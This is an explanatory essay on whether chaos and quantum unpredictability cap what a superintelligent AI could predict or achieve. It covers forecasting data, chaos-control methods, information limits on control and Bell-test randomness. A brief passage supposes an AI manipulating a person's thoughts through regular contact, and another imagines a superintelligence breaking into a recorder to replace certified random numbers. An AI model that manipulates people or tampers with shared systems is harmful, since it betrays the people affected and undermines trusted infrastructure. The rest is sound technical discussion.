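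A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that a short computer program can express the laws of physics, while a few images contain millions of bits, so few programs that short would match the images. But a program that reproduced the images would also have to describe the camera, the apple and the planet. A simpler program with the wrong physics might match them just as well.

Yudkowsky and titotal nearly agree on the principle. Yudkowsky had already said that uncorrelated bits carry no information, and the pixels of the video have almost no correlation with the attraction between two apples. titotal thinks that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same experiments, but not without them. A real AI could still have a large advantage, since it would have libraries of experimental results and could ask for more.

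### Whether the argument from chaos proves too much

The simplest argument for a low ceiling is that chaos makes the world too unpredictable for planning to achieve much, so a superintelligence could not greatly surpass us. Other critics object that nothing in this reasoning is specific to machines. A hundred thousand years ago, it would have suggested that no species could get far by planning, yet people have since wiped out smallpox and travelled to the Moon in a world just as chaotic.

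To rule out a superintelligence without also ruling out human achievement, the argument must also assume that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is. This assumption is hard to defend because it must be compatible with all the discoveries people will presumably go on to make, and it must cover every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system as well as predicting it. Without it, we can only estimate how much regularity remains, and the critics see no good reason to be confident that the answer is "not much".

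This reply is unfair to Heninger and Johnson, who claim low ceilings only for some tasks. Their conclusion about pinball applies equally to people, which isn't absurd, because people can't predict a dozen bounces either. The reply works better against Barak and Edelman's view of long-term strategy. If an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one, human executives must already be near the ceiling, and test scores are weak evidence for that. Narayanan and Kapoor state this premise openly for forecasting and persuasion, but they still need evidence for it.

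The critics also overstate their case a little. Not knowing how much regularity is left is no reason to expect a lot of it. People probably found many of the easiest patterns first, so the remaining ones may be harder to find and less useful. The number left surely differs between roulette and cell biology.

A limit on what any mind can know is also different from a limit on how far an AI could surpass people. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Such a system would not be omniscient, and chaos would limit its forecasts as it limits ours, but it would still be far more capable than humanity.

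### The gap between ordinary and top forecasters

Sotala uses data on human forecasters to argue that people are not generally close to the limits of prediction. The data come from the Good Judgment Project, in which Tetlock and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events, such as Greece remaining in the European Union until June 2012. The best participants, whom the project called superforecasters, had no particular expertise in most of the subjects.

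The project used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for completely wrong ones. For a yes-or-no question it equals 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25, about the same as someone who always gave 65% to the outcome that occurred. The other participants scored 0.37, which corresponds to always giving about 57%. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had improved to 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

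Sotala offers evidence against the argument that each extension of a forecast requires exponentially more measurement and computing. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts and had many questions to answer, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than other forecasters. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggests that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's examples, a professor predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts named two of these factors and developed no simulation. Sotala concludes that considering even slightly more factors might improve forecasts considerably, and that an AI with a larger working memory could consider many more.

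The data are good evidence that ordinary forecasters are much less accurate than they could be. In the simple chaotic system described earlier, tripling a forecast of 17 steps would require a starting measurement ten billion times as precise. The superforecasters had no such advantage over the other participants, who could read the same news. Luck must account for some of their lead in the first year, since the project chose them for their results, but a lead due to luck alone would not have lasted into the second.

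Superforecasters also reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret material. If true, this would mean that good reasoning can matter more than extra information. But the claim comes from an unnamed participant who spoke to a newspaper columnist, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

The same figures are weaker evidence of how far the best people are from the best achievable accuracy. On the second year's questions, the superforecasters beat someone who always said 50% by 0.43, and because a Brier score can't fall below zero, even a perfect forecaster could have beaten them by only 0.07. There might be more room for improvement on harder questions. Sotala notes that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away, but we can't tell from human scores alone whether a better mind would predict those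 events well or whether nobody could.

### Real limits well above human ability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts the limits on prediction and still expects AI to go far beyond people. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict "only marginally further ahead" than today's people and computers in a typical chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity. He also expects AI to greatly speed up progress in biology and other fields.

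The two predictions are compatible because tasks differ in how much they benefit from extra intelligence. Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, so more intelligence might not help much until somebody builds a bigger accelerator. Besides missing data and inherent unpredictability, Amodei lists the speed of the outside world, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as regulation and habit. Some of these obstacles weaken with time, because an intelligent system can help build the accelerator or devise faster experiments.

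Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on a bacterial system. Biologists had known of the system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people overlook much of what they could learn from their data. However, it is easier to see in hindsight which of many biological curiosities deserved attention. The factor of ten is an informed guess, and Amodei presents the essay's predictions as such.

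Researchers at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion from theory. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a high standard for superintelligence. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. One reason is that AI systems can be copied exactly and can share what they learn, while people cannot. But Genewein and colleagues also call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limit:

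| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or societies take time if simulations are not precise enough |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction and control |
| Computational complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computing |
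| Logic | No procedure can decide whether every program will stop |

Unpredictability is mainly a matter of ignorance, and several of the other limits are less strict in practice than they sound. Results about computational complexity, for instance, often describe the worst case, while approximate solutions to ordinary cases may take little computation. There can also be much room for progress on problems that need no new observations, as in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof, published by OpenAI in 2026, that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force.

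They also warn that we can't easily work out from their list whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. A limit on prediction makes a feat impossible only if every way of achieving it depends on that prediction. Nobody knows whether this is true of ageing. A treatment might require predicting what individual cells will do, or it might only need to change the average behaviour of billions of them, as many existing drugs do.

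## The case that a mind can control what it cannot predict

A doctor who prescribes such a drug can get the intended result without foreseeing what any single cell will do. Several critics of the AI Impacts essays think intelligence usually works this way, and some quote the mathematician John von Neumann as having said, "What we cannot predict, we shall control." These critics measure intelligence by the outcomes a mind can bring about, so they think a limit on its forecasts need not limit what it achieves. People can't forecast next month's weather, for example, but they build houses that stay dry in any weather.

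### Skill at pinball without long predictions

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, concludes that there is a limit to how well anyone can play, because the ball's path can't be predicted beyond 12 bounces. Critics reply that this doesn't follow, because expert players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and then send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Holding the ball removes the uncertainty about its speed and spin, so errors from one shot don't carry over to the next. The player only has to predict one shot at a time, however long the game lasts. One critic says professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and stop only because they are tired.

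Heninger describes the same strategy but treats it as evidence of a limit, since players have to stay away from the chaotic part of the table. The two sides agree about how experts play but disagree about what the task is. No player can keep the ball bouncing between three disks for long just by aiming it well at the start, but the highest achievable score may be higher than any player has reached. The critics seem right that scoring points is a better model of most real goals, because people usually care about a result and can choose how to get it.

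One critic imagines an agent with two actions. The first leads into an environment so chaotic that nobody can predict even one step ahead, and the second always gives the highest possible reward. The agent should always take the second action, and it doesn't need to learn anything about the chaos. Few real choices are this simple, but the example shows that we can't tell how well an agent will do just from how unpredictable its environment is.

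### How to hold an unstable system in place

Sometimes a mind cannot avoid the unstable region and has to keep control inside it. The simplest way requires no observation. A rigid pendulum balanced above its pivot normally falls over, because gravity makes any small tilt grow. But it will stay up if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough.

While the pivot accelerates upwards, the shaking adds to gravity and tips the rod further. While the pivot accelerates downwards, the shaking pushes the rod back towards upright. These pushes would cancel out if the tilt stayed the same. However, the rod leans slightly further while the push is towards upright, and the push is stronger when the rod leans further, so on average the shaking straightens the rod.

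For a weight on a light rod of length L, the shaking overcomes gravity if the pivot's top speed is greater than √(2gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 10-centimetre rod, that speed is 1.4 metres per second, which a pivot moving one centimetre above and below its middle position reaches at about 22 cycles per second. Fast vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which has a second rod hinged to the end of the first and otherwise moves chaotically, without any measurement of which way either rod is leaning.

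Other systems need a controller that watches and responds. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, describe a method for doing this with very small adjustments. It relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating cycles hidden in its motion. The system would follow one of these cycles for ever if it started exactly on it, but the cycles are unstable, so the slightest error makes it drift away. The method has five steps:

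1. Record the system's behaviour for a while and find some of these cycles in the data. The controller doesn't need to know the equations of motion.
2. Choose the cycle that gives the best performance. Measure in which direction errors around it grow, in which direction they shrink, and how the cycle moves when someone slightly changes an adjustable setting, such as a voltage.
3. Leave the system alone until it happens to come close to the chosen cycle.
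4. Measure how far off it is, and change the setting just enough that the next pass falls on the line along which errors shrink. The system then moves towards the cycle by itself.
5. Measure again on every pass and correct any new error. If the system escapes, return the setting to normal and wait for it to come back.

Weaker adjustments mean a longer wait at the third step, because the system has to come closer to the cycle by chance before the controller can catch it. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for the average wait and tested it on the Hénon map, a simple pair of equations that produces chaos. With the values they used, the formula implies that a controller limited to adjustments a tenth as large waits about 15 times as long. The simulated waits followed the formula well, with some variation. When Ott and colleagues added random noise, the system stayed close to the cycle most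 of the time, but the noise occasionally knocked it out, and the controller had to wait to catch it again.

Later in 1990, another group applied the method to a physical system, holding it in one cycle or another and switching between cycles at will. This flexibility is an advantage of chaos. Small adjustments to a system that repeats one stable cycle can change its behaviour only a little, but in a chaotic system they can select any of many different cycles. Ott and Spano (1995), in another article called *Controlling Chaos*, call it a paradox that the sensitivity that rules out long-range prediction also allows control by tiny adjustments.

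*Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* explains that the original method can't be applied directly to systems without friction, such as Heninger's idealised pinball table, because at some points on a cycle the usual calculation gives no separate directions of growth and shrinkage. The article extends the method to cover these cases.

A controller can also use a chaotic system's sensitivity to move it to a new state. Bollt (1995), in *Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport*, studies how to reach a chosen state quickly with small signals. The designers of NASA's Genesis mission used the related mathematics of unstable orbits to find a five-month return route to Earth, with a detour of three million kilometres, that needed no planned manoeuvres. But a single small nudge is useful only if the controller's uncertainty about the system's state is no larger than the nudge. Otherwise the error grows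 as fast as the intended change and hides it. Steering with one push far in advance therefore depends on prediction in a way that repeated correction does not.

### How much a controller has to observe

Control theorists have worked out how much information repeated correction requires. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, give the simplest form of the result. If errors grow by a factor a at every step, a controller can keep the system stable only if it receives more than log₂ a bits per step. When errors can grow in several independent directions, the requirements add up:

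minimum bits per step = log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …

The sum includes only the directions in which errors grow. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues explain this by balancing the growth of uncertainty against the detail in the sensor's messages. Suppose a pinball player knows the ball's path to within one millimetre, and each bounce makes the error five times larger. After one bounce, the ball could be anywhere in a range of five millimetres. A message identifying which fifth of the range it is in restores the original precision, and choosing between five equal possibilities takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The player can then correct the ball's path before the next bounce. With two such directions, the player would need about 4.6 bits per bounce.

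The table below shows what happens to a one-millimetre error when the player receives different amounts of information. It assumes that the player can push the ball freely between bounces, which real players can do only crudely, by nudging the machine.

| Bits received per bounce | Change in the error per bounce | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | × 2.5 | 3.3 |
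| 2 | × 1.25 | 13.4 |
| 3 | × 0.63 | never |

Prediction takes as many bits per bounce as control does, but a predictor needs all of them before the ball starts moving. Predicting 12 bounces takes about 28 extra bits of precision, which is why Heninger's player has to measure the ball's position to the width of an atom. Predicting 100 bounces takes about 232 bits, so the player would have to measure the position to about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is physically impossible. A controller could collect the same 232 bits from 100 measurements to the nearest millimetre. Control therefore requires continual measurement and quick action, but not long-range prediction.

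Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a more general limit. They measure control by how far it reduces a system's entropy:

largest reduction with observation ≤ largest reduction without observation + bits observed

Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and you can either turn it over or leave it. If you act without looking, the chance of heads stays at 50%. One look gives you one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the coin shows heads. But if you can put the coin down heads up, you don't need to know how it was lying. Catching a pinball is similar, because the flipper brings balls with many different speeds to rest in the same place.

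Touchette and Lloyd applied their limit to the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke and found that the sensor must supply at least as many bits per step as the system's Lyapunov exponent, measured in bits. A controller that adjusts a chaotic system without measuring its state only disturbs it. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends this kind of analysis to chaotic systems with many variables.

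These results give the minimum rate for stability alone, and good control usually takes a higher rate. According to *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015), random noise does not change the minimum rate for stabilizing a linear system, in which effects are proportional to their causes, but it affects the rate needed to keep the system within a chosen distance of its target. For nonlinear systems, the simple sum applies only to staying near a chosen point. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes keeping such a system within a wider region, or bringing it under control from any starting state, as a fundamentally different problem.

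Fast control can make up for poor prediction. The plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems hold it in place without being especially intelligent. A Japanese laboratory has built a robot that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching the human hand with a high-speed camera and choosing its move in time, so it would win even against someone who chose at random.

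These examples are good evidence that limits on prediction do not limit achievement. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would greatly surpass people, since people built the reactors and the robot. A more intelligent mind might design better sensors or find better places to intervene, but much of the success in each case comes from speed.

### How small advantages accumulate

A mind can also do well with poor predictions if it acts many times. Suppose a player makes even bets, each for the same stake, and has a 52% chance of winning each one. Knowing about this advantage reduces the entropy of a bet by only about 0.001 bits compared with a fair coin, so by the standards of forecasting the outcome is almost completely random. Yet the player is very likely to come out ahead in the long run:

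| Number of bets | Average profit (stakes) | Typical size of luck (stakes) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | more than 99.99% |

The average profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A player who wins 51% of the time has half the advantage of one who wins 52%, and needs four times as many bets to be equally sure of a profit. If the player who wins 52% of the time stakes 4% of their current money on each bet instead of a fixed amount, they will typically have about 3,000 times their starting money after 10,000 bets.

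This assumes that the bets are independent and that the advantage lasts. A company that makes thousands of small pricing decisions may nearly meet these conditions, but an investor whose holdings all fall in the same crash does not. Competitors may also notice a profitable pattern and remove it.

Repetition helps in a different way when every step of a plan has to succeed. It lets the planner recover from mistakes, which can help far more than slightly better foresight. The earlier plan needed 20 correct predictions, each 90% likely. If the planner notices each failure at once and can make a second attempt with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 82% of the time, compared with 12% without second attempts and 19% with slightly better predictions.

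### Where control fails

One participant in the dispute argued that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. This is true over short periods, because a controller has to know roughly what its next adjustment will do or it could push the wrong way and make things worse. But it doesn't have to predict what the system would do if left alone. A cyclist can't predict where a riderless bicycle will be in a minute, but can predict fairly accurately where it will be if they ride it. In such cases the ability to predict comes from the control. The difficulty of prediction is still closely connected to the difficulty of control, though some critics of Heninger deny this. The data-rate theorem shows that when errors grow faster, control requires more sensing, and the same growth shortens forecasts.

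Slow or unreliable sensing is a more serious problem. If each correction in pinball comes three bounces late, the error has already grown 125-fold. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) calculate each nudge one or more cycles in advance to control systems that move too fast for the usual method. This gives the controller more time, but every extra cycle multiplies the measurement error, so slow controllers still depend on prediction.

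Missing measurements can make control impossible even when the rest are excellent. In the model of Minero and colleagues, disturbances can be arbitrarily large, and the aim is to keep the average squared error from growing without limit. If the error grows fivefold between measurements, its square grows 25-fold, so the controller fails if it loses at least one measurement in 25. The same limit might help someone who gets away from a manipulator. If someone's thoughts are chaotic enough that an AI can influence them only through regular contact, a few weeks alone in the countryside might end the influence.

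A controller also has to be strong enough. Suppose it can move the ball by at most one millimetre after each bounce, while errors still grow fivefold. An error of 0.2 millimetres becomes one millimetre, which the controller can cancel. An error of 0.3 millimetres becomes 1.5, which the controller can reduce only to 0.5. The next bounce increases it to 2.5 millimetres, and the controller can no longer catch up. Any error above 0.25 millimetres will keep growing, and greater intelligence cannot raise that limit without a stronger push or an earlier correction. Opponents make control harder because they can push back or act at random.

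This objection holds for a particular system and set of tools, but there may be another way to reach the goal. Even if it is never possible to stop a hurricane, one critic suggests reducing the damage by changing, decades in advance, the tax and insurance rules that encourage people to build on the coast.

The strongest objection concerns single, irreversible decisions. A mind that can make only one bet at 52% has a 48% chance of losing it, and it can't use later observations to correct the result. Many decisions that look like this are partly reversible. A company can try a product in one city before it builds a factory, and a government can give a policy an expiry date. But a trial is informative only if it resembles the real thing, and some decisions, such as whether to start a war, allow no realistic trial. For these, a mind has to rely on its forecast, so the limits on prediction apply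 in full.

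## Whether some events are unpredictable to every possible mind

When a decision can be made only once, it matters whether a better mind could have predicted the result. Quantum mechanics gives only the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour. Albert Einstein thought the theory was incomplete and that a fuller description of the atom would remove the need for probabilities. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large class of such fuller descriptions by experiment.

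### A game that fixed instructions can't win often enough

The best-known version of Bell's test is CHSH, named after the initials of the four physicists who devised it, and it works like a game. Two players, Alice and Bob, may agree on any plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once a round has begun. Each receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and answers +1 or −1. They win if their answers match, unless both bits are 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

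Suppose each player carries instructions that fix an answer to either bit. To win every time, Alice's answer to 0 must match both of Bob's answers, and her answer to 1 must match Bob's answer to 0. But then her answer to 1 also matches Bob's answer to 1, and they lose when both bits are 1. Any set of instructions fails for at least one of the four combinations, so the players can't win more than 75% of rounds on average. Physicists usually write the score as:

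S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

Here E(a,b) is the average product of the two answers when Alice's bit is a and Bob's is b. The chance of winning is 1/2 + S/8, so fixed instructions can't give an S above 2.

Alice and Bob can do better if they share two entangled particles, whose joint quantum state can't be described one particle at a time. Each takes one particle, uses their bit to choose a direction in which to measure it, and answers with the result. With the best directions, they win about 85% of rounds, and S reaches 2√2, or about 2.83.

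Early experiments had loopholes. In some, a signal could have passed between the particles in time to affect the results, and in others the detectors missed so many particles that the recorded ones might not have been typical. In *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) closed both loopholes at once, using electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart. Light needs 4.27 microseconds to travel that far, and each laboratory selected its measurement direction and finished measuring in slightly less. The experiment recorded wins in 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. Fixed instructions would have up to a 3.9% chance of doing at least that well, so the result alone was only moderately strong evidence.

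Other groups soon found violations with photons, and much larger experiments have followed. Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (*Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*, 2024) ran 1.34 billion rounds in Zurich with two superconducting circuits 30 metres apart and measured an S of 2.271. If the rounds were independent, that is about 3,000 standard errors above 2.

These experiments leave three main explanations. The results may not exist until somebody measures them, which would be objective chance. One measurement may influence the other faster than light. Or the choices of measurement direction may not have been independent of the particles. A Bell test can't decide between these explanations, so it doesn't prove that objective chance exists.

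### Why no predictor could do better than a coin toss

Bell tests imply that no mind can know in advance what Alice and Bob would observe for every choice of directions, provided that Alice can choose freely and messages cannot travel faster than light. Suppose a mind did know this. Since S is above 2, one player's result must depend on the other's choice in some rounds. If the mind told Bob which rounds these were, he could work out Alice's choice from his own result, however far away she was. Alice could then use her choices to send him messages faster than light.

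*No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (Colbeck and Renner, 2010) rules out even a predictor that is right only 60% of the time, using a chain of many measurements. Alice and Bob share particles that always give the same result when both measure in the same direction. They number a series of directions, each turned slightly from the one before, until the last is the exact reverse of the first. Alice uses the even-numbered directions and Bob uses the odd-numbered ones.

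Now suppose a predictor's information makes +1 more likely than −1 when Alice measures in the first direction. Bob's result in the next direction almost always agrees with hers, so +1 must be nearly as likely for him, and so on along the chain. But in the reversed direction +1 and −1 change places, so +1 must be the less likely result there. The predictor's advantage can't be larger than the small disagreements along the chain allow. With N directions for each player, the highest possible accuracy is:

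1/2 + N sin²(π/4N)

| Directions for each player | Highest accuracy in predicting Alice's first result |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 50.6% |
| 1,000 | 50.06% |

Every row concerns the same measurement, so if quantum theory is right about the longest chains, the limit for that measurement is 50%. Experiments cannot confirm this directly because small instrument errors add up along a long chain.

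Colbeck and Renner assume that experimenters can choose a measurement independently of everything except later events that the choice could affect. They also assume that quantum theory is correct, both in its statistics and in its account of how a measuring device interacts with a particle. From these assumptions, they conclude that no further information could improve the quantum prediction for any measurement, including those whose outcomes are not equally likely.

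Critics have attacked both the assumptions and the last step. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, object that the free-choice assumption includes much more than free choice, and would make Bohmian mechanics, a well-known deterministic theory, incompatible with free will. Landsman (2015), in *On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem*, gives a stricter proof and finds that it needs several additional technical assumptions, including that a small change in the quantum state changes the hidden theory's probabilities only slightly. Landsman concludes that the theorem restricts more informative theories but doesn't rule them out.

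The newest criticism is that one step of the argument is circular. To extend their result from even odds to uneven ones, Colbeck and Renner turn an uneven measurement into a set of even ones. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, argues that this assumes a rival theory's predictive power changes in the same way as quantum theory's, which is what they were trying to prove. If Lin is right, a better theory might improve on a 70% forecast, though quantum mechanics would limit the improvement.

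The result still holds for events with even odds. Lin derives it without assuming free choice, as long as nobody can use the extra information to send messages faster than light, and the rival models that Ghirardi and Romano constructed also give no advantage in predicting these events. One class of events is enough to answer whether anything is unpredictable to every mind in our world, so the disputed step matters less here than it does for the foundations of physics.

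### Certified random numbers

Engineers already use this reasoning to make random numbers. A high score in Bell's game can show that the numbers were unpredictable, because no list prepared in advance would have produced that score. Statistical tests on the numbers alone cannot show this, because somebody may already have a copy of them. *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem* (2009) reported 42 unpredictable numbers, with 99% confidence. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reported 1,024 bits that nobody could have predicted under any theory that forbids faster-than-light signals and allows independent choices of measurement.

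*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public service that has since been built on this method, a beacon in Colorado that publishes 512 certified bits at a time. It succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts during its first 40 days. Besides the two physical assumptions, the certificate requires accurate clocks, accurate distances, and recording equipment that is secure and records correctly. A superintelligence might still break into the recorder and replace the numbers.

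The players in these methods need random bits before they can start, but Kulikov and colleagues showed that weakly random bits are enough. They allowed for an adversary who could guess each input bit correctly with a probability of up to 50.75%, whatever else the adversary knew. From about nine hours of measurements, they extracted 20.4 million almost perfectly random bits, with a failure probability of one in a trillion. According to *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), a review of the field, no classical procedure can extract such bits from a single weak source.

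The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Say They've Achieved Perfect Randomness* (2026) described the result as mathematically certifiable perfect randomness. That describes the output fairly, but the procedure would certify nothing if some hidden fact had completely fixed the input bits and the adversary knew that fact.

### What the interpretations of quantum mechanics imply for a predictor

Physicists disagree about what explains quantum probabilities. In Bohmian mechanics, also called pilot-wave theory, particles always have exact positions and a wave guides their motion. The starting positions determine every result, and distant particles can influence each other instantly, which accounts for the Bell test results. But in the usual form of the theory, people can't use the exact positions to improve on quantum forecasts.

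*Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Uncertainty* (Fankhauser, 2023) finds an exception. In a Bohmian world, an observer might in principle learn the hidden positions and know Alice's result in advance. But the observer couldn't reliably tell Alice, because passing on the record would disturb it. If the record survived, Alice could use it to send a message faster than light. At best, then, a Bohmian predictor would have private knowledge that it couldn't share or let anyone else check.

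In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state of the universe evolves deterministically, and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of it. A predictor with enough computing power could list the branches and their probabilities, but it couldn't name the one result an observer will see, because a different version of the observer will see each result. Heninger thinks even a superintelligence probably couldn't determine which branch to expect.

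Superdeterminism leaves the most room for prediction. On this view, earlier events fix both the particles' properties and the experimenters' choices, and the two are correlated in just the way that produces the Bell results. Particles could then carry fixed instructions after all, and no influence would have to travel faster than light. A mind that knew the relevant earlier events could predict everything.

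No Bell test can refute this, because nobody can prove when a random bit came into existence. Hensen and colleagues could exclude only theories in which the inputs become fixed up to 690 nanoseconds before the equipment records them. However, the correlation would have to persist if the experimenters chose their directions by any method, including a laser, a die or a page of a novel. Nobody has found a way to read the supposed hidden facts. Colbeck and Renner note that a device that guessed experimenters' choices before they made them would refute the assumption of free choice.

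| View | Does the past fix the result? | Could a mind inside the world predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective chance | No | No |
| Bohmian mechanics | Yes | Not in any way it could share |
| Many worlds | Every result occurs | It could list the results, but not say which one Alice will see |
| Superdeterminism | Yes | Perhaps, if it could learn the hidden facts |

Determinism alone is therefore little help to a predictor. Fankhauser points out that any theory of chance can be turned into a deterministic one by including in its starting state a list of everything that will happen. Laplace's intelligence could read that list from outside the world, but anyone inside the world would learn each entry only when the event happened. A Bohmian world has no objective chance, but its inhabitants would face the same irreducible error as if it did.

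### How fast small uncertainties become large ones

Quantum chance limits what a mind can achieve only if it affects things the mind cares about. It can do so directly, as when a detector sounds an alarm because an atom has decayed. Otherwise, chaos has to magnify the quantum uncertainty, and the time this takes varies widely.

In Heninger's pinball example, quantum mechanics describes the ball as a wave packet, which gives the probability of finding it in each place. The packet starts small. Its centre follows the path that ordinary mechanics predicts, while its width grows at the same exponential rate as a measurement error. Once the packet is several centimetres wide, one or two more bounces spread it across the whole machine. A quantum calculation would then give a chance of finding the ball almost anywhere, so it would not extend the forecast.

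Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips made a similar calculation for billiards in *Origin of Probabilities and Their Application to the Multiverse* (2012), and found that quantum uncertainty makes the balls' paths unpredictable after about eight collisions. The number is small because billiard balls travel a long way between collisions. By the pinball formula, a ball with a radius of three centimetres that rolls a metre between collisions multiplies its error by about 67 at each one, compared with five for the pinball.

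They also claim that all successful practical uses of probability originate in quantum fluctuations. In a coin toss, they say, the random motion of molecules makes the timing of nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond, which is long enough for the coin to make about half a turn. That estimate depends heavily on how fast the coin spins. The coin in the earlier example, which made 40 full turns per second, would complete only 4% of a turn in a millisecond, so small timing errors would rarely change how it landed. The general claim also seems too strong. People can sensibly bet at odds of ten to one on the millionth digit of pi, although no physical process determines that digit.

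Gravity can also magnify errors enormously. In *Gargantuan Chaotic Gravitational Three-Body Systems and Their Irreversibility to the Planck Length* (2020), Tjarda Boekholt, Simon Portegies Zwart and Mauri Valtonen simulated three bodies that start at rest and fall towards one another. They used arithmetic with far more digits than usual, ran each simulation forwards and then backwards, and checked whether the bodies returned to where they had started. If they didn't, rounding errors had grown too large for the simulation to be reversed. Using more digits made more of the simulations reversible, but some needed an extraordinary number.

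Boekholt and colleagues applied the pattern to three massive black holes and concluded that forecasting up to 5% of such systems would require a precision finer than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Many physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to break down at that scale. If the black holes began three light-years apart, their positions would have to be correct to about 51 digits. This limit applies only to a minority of systems with a special starting arrangement. Passing stars also pull on real black holes, which would make the forecast wrong long before the Planck length mattered.

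In turbulent fluids the limit may be much stricter. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, and in the standard theory an eddy half as wide takes about 63% as long. Suppose an error needs one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide. The total time for it to reach the largest eddies, which turn over in time T, is then at most:

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7T

The sum stays below 2.7T no matter how small the original error was. In a simple chaotic system, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount, but here the added time shrinks towards zero.

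In *Spontaneous Stochasticity Amplifies Even Thermal Noise to the Largest Scales of Turbulence in a Few Eddy Turnover Times*, Dmytro Bandak, Alexei Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) found that even the random motion of molecules is enough to make the course of a turbulent flow unpredictable, although the statistics across many flows remain predictable. Their evidence comes from theoretical estimates and a shell model, which represents the eddies of each size with a few numbers, so the result may not hold for the full equations of fluid flow. If it does, it will strengthen the case that the butterfly effect limits weather forecasts.

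In classical physics, a mind that knew the path of every molecule could calculate thermal noise, so the noise isn't objective chance. But no mind could measure every molecule in a river, and even if one did, quantum uncertainty would soon make its calculation inaccurate.

### Chaos in the brain

A planner would often most like to predict people. AI Impacts has gathered evidence that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically, but can also behave non-chaotically under other conditions or in response to other stimuli. Recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity look unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise in them, except in unusual cases such as an epileptic seizure.

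In neurons that do behave chaotically, the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold, is typically less than a second. How long a copy of a brain could match the original's chaotic activity depends on both the Lyapunov time and the size of the initial error. With a Lyapunov time of one second, an error of one part in a million would take about 14 seconds to become as large as the activity itself. AI Impacts is therefore too strict in concluding that even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching within a second. But a copy that diverged after 14 seconds, or even a minute, would still be no use for predicting what the original brain's owner will do next week.

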